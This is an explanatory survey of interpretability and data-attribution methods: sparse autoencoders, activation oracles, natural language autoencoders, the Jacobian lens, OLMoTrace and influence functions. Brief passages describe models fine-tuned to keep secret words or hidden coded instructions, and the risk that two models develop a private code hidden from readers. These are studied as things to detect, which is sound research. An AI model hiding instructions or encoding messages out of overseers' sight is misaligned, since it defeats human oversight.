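Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes crosscoders, for finding features spread over several layers, and transcoders, for describing what an MLP layer computes rather than what the activations contain. Its widest dictionaries have about a million features but exist for only four layers of each model, and those for the other layers have at most about 260,000. If the relation from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over, the rarest concepts users can expect to find are those named about once every million tokens. Today's public tools therefore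 cover more models and layers than Anthropic's 2024 inventory, but in less detail.

### Absorption, random seeds and simple baselines

A broad feature can be inactive on some of the examples it appears to cover. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described features that seemed to represent words beginning with a particular letter, such as S, but were inactive on certain words beginning with that letter. A more specific feature for the word had absorbed the information about its spelling. The training objective encourages this because it penalizes using two features more than using one. Similarly, a London feature might be inactive whenever a Camden feature is active, so anyone using it to find texts about London would miss those about Camden.

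McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. The first part of the dictionary has to rebuild the activations by itself, as does each larger part that contains it. This is meant to keep the broad features in the first part complete. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page claims the training resolves flaws and finds more useful concepts, but this is the developer's own summary and gives no figures.

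Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 shared about 30% of their features when only the random starting point differed. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, but not a list of the features the model uses. Older designs, which penalise the strength of features, were more stable. Two different dictionaries can both rebuild the activations well, but one run is not enough to count a model's concepts. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra runs with different random seeds for some dictionaries, so users can check whether a feature appears again.

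The results against simple baselines have been disappointing. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification datasets to test whether dictionaries improve probes, including under conditions where they expected features to help, such as few training examples or wrong labels. Probes that used features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

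Defenders reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts, and that probes work better for known ones. Templeton and colleagues make a similar case. They built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find features, but could not interpret any of the probe directions, and most failed to steer Sonnet as intended. Anthropic is still developing the method. In its *Circuits Updates* (2026), members of its fellowship programme present autoencoders that work on averages over whole conversation turns.

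An inventory is meant to discover features, so the weak classification results matter less than the missing features and the disagreement between runs. But sparse autoencoders have also failed at discovery. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that they found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT, the kind of model that had shown the risk of guessing in advance which features a model uses.

### Asking a second model about the activations

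A label has to fit every text that activates a feature, so it is usually short and general. Other methods describe in words the activations at one point in a text. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes activations from one run of a model and inserts them into a different prompt, for example one that asks for a description. The model then continues that prompt, and it needs no special training to do so.

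Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for the task. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each token whose activations it receives, and a question such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, the software adds the activations v to the oracle's own activations h, rescaled to the same length:

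$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, and in others, yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it received activations from up to 20 tokens and predicted the tokens before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text.

An oracle's convincing answer may come from its own weights rather than from the activations it is given. The oracle is a copy of the same model, so if the activations identify the Space Needle and it is asked for the date, it can supply 1962 without reading the date from them. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the oracle on models that had learned something new in fine-tuning. They used twenty versions of Gemma 2, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle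 had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, and the word was not in the prompt.

The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. When versions of Llama 3.3 followed coded instructions that they were trained not to reveal, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52%. It could also recover biographical facts that researchers had added to a model's weights. These results are evidence that oracles can read content a model has retained as well as the text it is processing. But most of the oracle's answers about secret words were wrong, and in one of three secret-keeping tests it did worse than a method that needs no access to activations, in which researchers let the model continue a message that began "The secret is".

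Later versions read more of the model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe from Choi and colleagues in which the oracle receives activations from every layer, for up to 2,048 tokens of text. More input does not make an oracle's answers easier to check, however. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers from public oracles were too generic to check. It also reports that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. One team reduced invented answers by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agreed often enough.

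Activations may also contain information that an oracle does not report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle can therefore add false entries to a catalogue and leave gaps in it, and readers could not detect either from its answers alone.

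### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed questions with open-ended descriptions. One model, the verbaliser, describes activations in writing. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activations close to the originals, and the score is the share of variance explained, calculated like the R² of a probe. Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on another model's summaries of texts. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this step, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

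The reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code in their choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records included a reference to a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. False claims did not become rarer with training, even as the reconstruction score rose.

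The reconstructor helps somewhat in finding the false claims. Deleting a true statement from a description usually damaged the rebuilt activations more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to settle individual cases. All these checks work only for statements about the input text, which anyone can read, and not for statements about the model's internal reasoning.

A stronger test is to change the description and see how the model's output changes. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the previous line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

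That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edited description did not specify which number to write, so this is better evidence that the original description captured something the model used.

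A description can also lead researchers to facts they can check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the answer began. The descriptions did not identify specific training documents, but they led the researchers to suspect faulty data and find examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Neuronpedia now offers natural language autoencoders to the public, so others can try this kind of investigation on open models.

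### Words a model is ready to say

Activations also contain information that a model can use but not readily put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the part that it can. A small change to the activations at one layer changes the probabilities of the words the model writes now and later. The researchers measured this effect at many positions in 1,000 texts and averaged it:

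$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here h is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and "final" refers to the last layer. The method, called the Jacobian lens, multiplies new activations by the table J, then applies the model's usual step for predicting words to produce a ranked list of tokens. Averaging picks out what the activations generally make the model likely to output, rather than their effect in one sentence.

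In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The list at successive layers included "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven", none of which appeared in the copied text. In another test, Sonnet had to think of a sport, and "Soccer" was near the top of the list just before it answered. When the researchers swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, Sonnet answered "Rugby".

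The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. It accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations at every layer. To test whether it affects what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues extracted a representation of each concept and split it into the part in the J-space, which typically made up 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder. Swapping the lens directions themselves, without first extracting a representation, succeeded in 88%.

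Good causal evidence therefore supports the lens as a guide to what a model can put into words, but it would make a narrow inventory. Sonnet could continue a passage with a suitable adjective although "adjective" was not on the list. The word appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech. A model can thus use grammatical knowledge that the lens does not show as a word. The basic lens is also limited to single tokens, so it has no entry for a multi-token name such as "Space Needle", although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

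The scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for the written descriptions and the figure of less than 10% for the J-space measure different things, so the descriptions may not capture as much more as the gap suggests. The reconstructor is a language model, so a description that identifies the topic and style of a passage may allow it to recompute grammar and other details that the description never mentions. A high score therefore shows that the activations can be predicted from the description, which may still omit some of what they contain.

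### What the supplied texts leave out

Dictionaries, oracles and lenses all work on activations, which exist only while a model processes text, so someone has to supply a text that makes the model use a given piece of retained content. Anthropic trained its 2024 dictionaries on text that included no conversations in the format Claude's users see. McDougall and colleagues adapted theirs to chat models using prompts from public collections and the models' own replies. But a dictionary is unlikely to have a feature for a small-town architect if no text in its training sample is about her, even if the model's weights hold her name.

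A knowledge crawl could supply better texts. Researchers could crawl an open model, run it on each name the crawl produced, and record which features became active. This might reveal associations missing from the model's answers about an entity, but it wouldn't cover entities that the crawl missed.

Even a complete dictionary would list concepts rather than statements. Features for Seattle, towers and world's fairs could all be active on a sentence about the Space Needle, regardless of whether the model would date the tower to 1962 or 1964. To find out which date it has retained, a researcher still has to ask the model or change its activations and see which date it gives.

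## Tracing outputs back to training documents

When a model dates the Space Needle to 1962, a user may want to know where the date came from. A search of the training corpus can show which documents contain the same words. It is harder to find the documents without which the model would have given a different or less confident answer. A document that shares none of the output's words may still have had a large effect on it.

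### Matching a response against the corpus

The tool presented in *OLMoTrace* compares OLMo's responses with all of the model's training data, including the data for post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter version, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. From each position in the response, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. Runs cannot continue past the end of a sentence, and the tool drops any run that lies inside a longer one.
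2. It keeps the runs made up of the rarest tokens. To find them, it multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the lowest products, about one run for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt together with the response.

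A suffix array makes the first step fast. At each position in the response, the program looks up the remaining text in the sorted list. The longest match is always next to where that text would go, so one lookup per position is enough.

The second step favours distinctive phrases over long ones. Suppose each token of "at the end of the" makes up one in 50 tokens of the corpus, and "Space" and "Needle" each make up one in 100,000. Multiplying these frequencies gives about 1 in 300 million for the longer phrase and 1 in 10 billion for "Space Needle", so the tool would keep "Space Needle" first. Liu (2025) reports in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* that the runs the tool selects average 10.4 tokens.

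In a test on 98 conversations whose responses averaged 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top-ranked documents averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. A human expert had rated the results of an earlier version slightly higher than GPT-4o did.

These ratings measure whether a document is on the right topic, not whether it affected the response. The developers warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

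### Outputs without an exact match

Changing a single word breaks an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for code, where a model may copy a program's structure but rename its variables. The researchers took fragments from a collection of 100,000 code snippets, replaced some recurring names with random strings, and checked how highly each method ranked the original snippet. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the original ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, 1/3 when it ranks third and so on, then averages these scores over all the searches.

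| Length of the code fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search by Gurioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

The hybrid search uses a small model to pick 100 snippets similar to the fragment, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with it. A renamed word changes only the few sequences that contain it, but it splits a long OLMoTrace match into short pieces that occur in many other programs. Very short fragments rarely contain a renamed word, which explains why OLMoTrace did better on those.

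Renaming therefore makes exact matching less effective, but it still works in some cases. The gap between the hybrid search and OLMoTrace may also be slightly exaggerated, because it seems that OLMoTrace received only altered fragments while the hybrid search received unaltered ones half the time. All the fragments came from the collection, so each had a source to find.

A model's output may have no exact match in its training data, even when the model assigns a high probability to every token. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia continue excerpts from 160 Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, five times each. They picked out the stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 90% and cut them into overlapping windows of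 six tokens. Of 4,701 windows, 59% had no exact match in The Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The share ranged from 33% for drugs to 75% for nuclear physics.

High confidence is therefore poor evidence of copying. A technical term or a familiar sentence pattern may leave few alternatives for each next token, even if nobody has written those six tokens in a row before. The 59% figure is also rough. The index split text into tokens differently from Pythia, which may have hidden some matches, but about a fifth of the windows repeated part of the prompt. Because the prompts came from The Pile, these repeats added matches that are weak evidence of what the model retained.

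### How influence functions work

Measuring exactly what one document contributed would require retraining the model without it and comparing the two models. Doing this for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one document had counted slightly more in training.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over the corpus for a model with weights θ, and L(x, θ) the loss on document x. Giving x a small extra weight ε changes the weights that training would settle on to

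$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\left\{J(\theta)+\varepsilon L(x,\theta)\right\}$$

The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each of the model's weights increases. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J + ε∇L(x) = 0. Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the weights would move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(x,\theta)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

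H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the average loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place. For an output measure f, such as the log probability of the answer "1962", the influence of x is then

$$I_f(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Suppose a model had only one weight, and a page about the Space Needle had a loss gradient of −2, so that raising the weight would make the page easier to predict. With a curvature of 4, extra training on the page would raise the weight by 2/4 = 0.5 for each unit of ε. If the log probability of "1962" rises by 3 for each unit of the weight, the page's influence is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. With a curvature of 1, moving the weight would increase the loss on the rest of the corpus less, so the weight would rise by 2 and the influence would be 6.

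The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but language model training usually stops before reaching one. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret the scores as measuring how strongly the trained model responds to extra weight on a sentence, not as directly predicting the effect of retraining without it.

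### Making the calculation feasible

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries. A method called EK-FAC approximates H by ignoring interactions between layers and building each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one based on activations and the other on gradients. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 50 billion parameters. They found that the influential texts had a more abstract connection to the output in larger models than in smaller ones.

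Most of the computation in tracing an output goes into scoring the documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking a whole corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for 80 questions per model.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the entire training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a sample. The corpus was the web collection C4, which contains 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers by random projection and stores the result for reuse in later queries. The index for the corpus's 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

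TrackStar also scales every compressed gradient to the same length. Without this step, long, irrelevant passages tended to rank highest because their gradients were large, and the method rarely found a passage that stated the fact in question.

Later work reduces the computation needed in other ways. *TiKMiX* (2025) scores documents in groups, which helps developers choose a training mix but cannot trace a single fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the snapshots that developers save during training, so it doesn't require another run from scratch.

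### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 on 5,415 facts. They used another model to judge whether the passages each method found stated the fact. They then trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact.

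| Method tested by Chang and colleagues | Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.7% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 33.8% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The ordinary word search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the answer. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the facts had less effect (+0.52%) than those TrackStar found (+0.90%).

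The last column favours TrackStar, though, because one more training step changes the weights according to the passage's gradient, and TrackStar selects passages by their gradients. The test also measures what a passage would add to a finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during the original training. If a model learned a fact early in training, it would gain little from another passage stating it.

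Many of the influential passages contained only part of the fact. When the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have predicted the place from the name. When the fact was a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast about games and comics for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

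The method can also help explain errors. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers that their test had marked wrong, and for 28.5% they found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were also correct, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. In a catalogue of a model's knowledge, the method could help separate entries based on a statement in the corpus from entries the model inferred from a name.

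As models grew and trained on more text, the documents TrackStar retrieved more often stated the fact being traced. Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. Both results would fit a shift from texts that share words with the output to texts that share its meaning, even though they may seem to conflict, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Specific sources for facts, shared ones for procedures

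Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare factual recall with simple mathematics in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required the models to do arithmetic, find the slope between two points or solve an equation.

Across all 5 million documents, the influence scores for one slope question tended to correlate with those for other slope questions, even though the numbers in the questions were different. Scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated, so each fact depended on largely separate documents. Scores were also mostly uncorrelated for questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the correlation between slope questions.

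The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. Answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the sample, in documents that did not rank as influential.

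The influential documents for mathematics often contained a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that gave the formula or implemented it in code. This suggests that models learn a procedure from many examples and apply it to new numbers. It also means that a list of sources for a skill would differ from one for a fact, because the same documents would appear under every question that uses the skill.

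A sample of 2.5 billion tokens could have missed rare documents that mattered more, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such basic arithmetic. The calculation also left out the fine-tuning data and the attention layers, so it cannot settle cases like the one where OLMo wrote a step that appears word for word in its post-training data.

### Retraining without the documents

The most direct test of an influence score is to remove the highest-scoring texts and train again. Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical patterns, training small models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they scored each training sentence by how much it supported the model's preference for a correct sentence over an incorrect one. They set aside sentences that contained the pattern and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about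 2.5% of the corpus.

Models trained without these sentences did worse on new examples than models trained without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns and all five starting points the researchers tried. The extra loss of accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 points on the others. Removing sentences that BM25 selected for sharing the test's vocabulary also lowered accuracy less.

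This is strong evidence that influence functions can find groups of sentences that matter, including sentences that a search for the pattern would miss, but it doesn't show that they can identify the source of a single fact. Removing one document may change a model less than changing the random seed used in training, so even retraining without that document would give an unreliable answer.

Results for facts are weaker. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on the full corpus and on a version without the sentences most likely to teach particular facts. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one.

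On facts supported by at least ten such sentences in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some of the remaining correct answers may have come from sentences the filter missed, and others may have been guesses based on related facts, since the test offered a list of possible answers. The model may therefore have had no single source for many of the facts it got right.

For the 261 facts that the Wikipedia model learned only with the sentences included, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names, even with the best influence method. With K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, two-thirds mentioned just one name. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name in a short text more weight. By contrast, for one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top-ranked sentences contained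 it.

Facts are harder to trace when many documents state them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. The attribution method EK-FAC found 70% of these documents when each fact appeared in one document, and 45% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

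Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p makes the gradient a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. A token the model has learned well, such as "1962" in a page about the Space Needle, therefore adds almost nothing to the page's score, while the less predictable words around it add a lot. This may also help explain why passages stating a fact ranked poorly in the study by Chang and colleagues.

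Using the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. On an older benchmark of real facts, changing only the loss improved the results of retraining tests by up to 4.9 times. Yu and colleagues tested these changes only on fine-tuned models, and pretraining uses far more text.

### When the corpus is secret

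Both kinds of tracing require the training documents, and influence functions also require the weights, so outsiders can't properly use either method on models such as GPT-5 or Claude. If a developer releases the weights but not the corpus, a researcher could calculate an influence score for any public web page. The score would estimate the effect of adding the page to the training data, but it wouldn't show whether the page was already there.

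Searching the public web can partly substitute for searching a model's training data. Liu describes a compact index that covers 83 terabytes of text, including the pages Common Crawl collected between January and July 2025. A match means that the text was available online, but the developer may not have used it. If there is no match, the model may still have learned the text from licensed books, private data or the output of other models.

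Developers can trace their own models, but doing so takes a lot of storage. An index of Olmo 3's main training mix would take up about 3,200 terabytes if it needed as much space as Chang and colleagues' index for the same amount of text. Outsiders could not check the results without access to the same documents.
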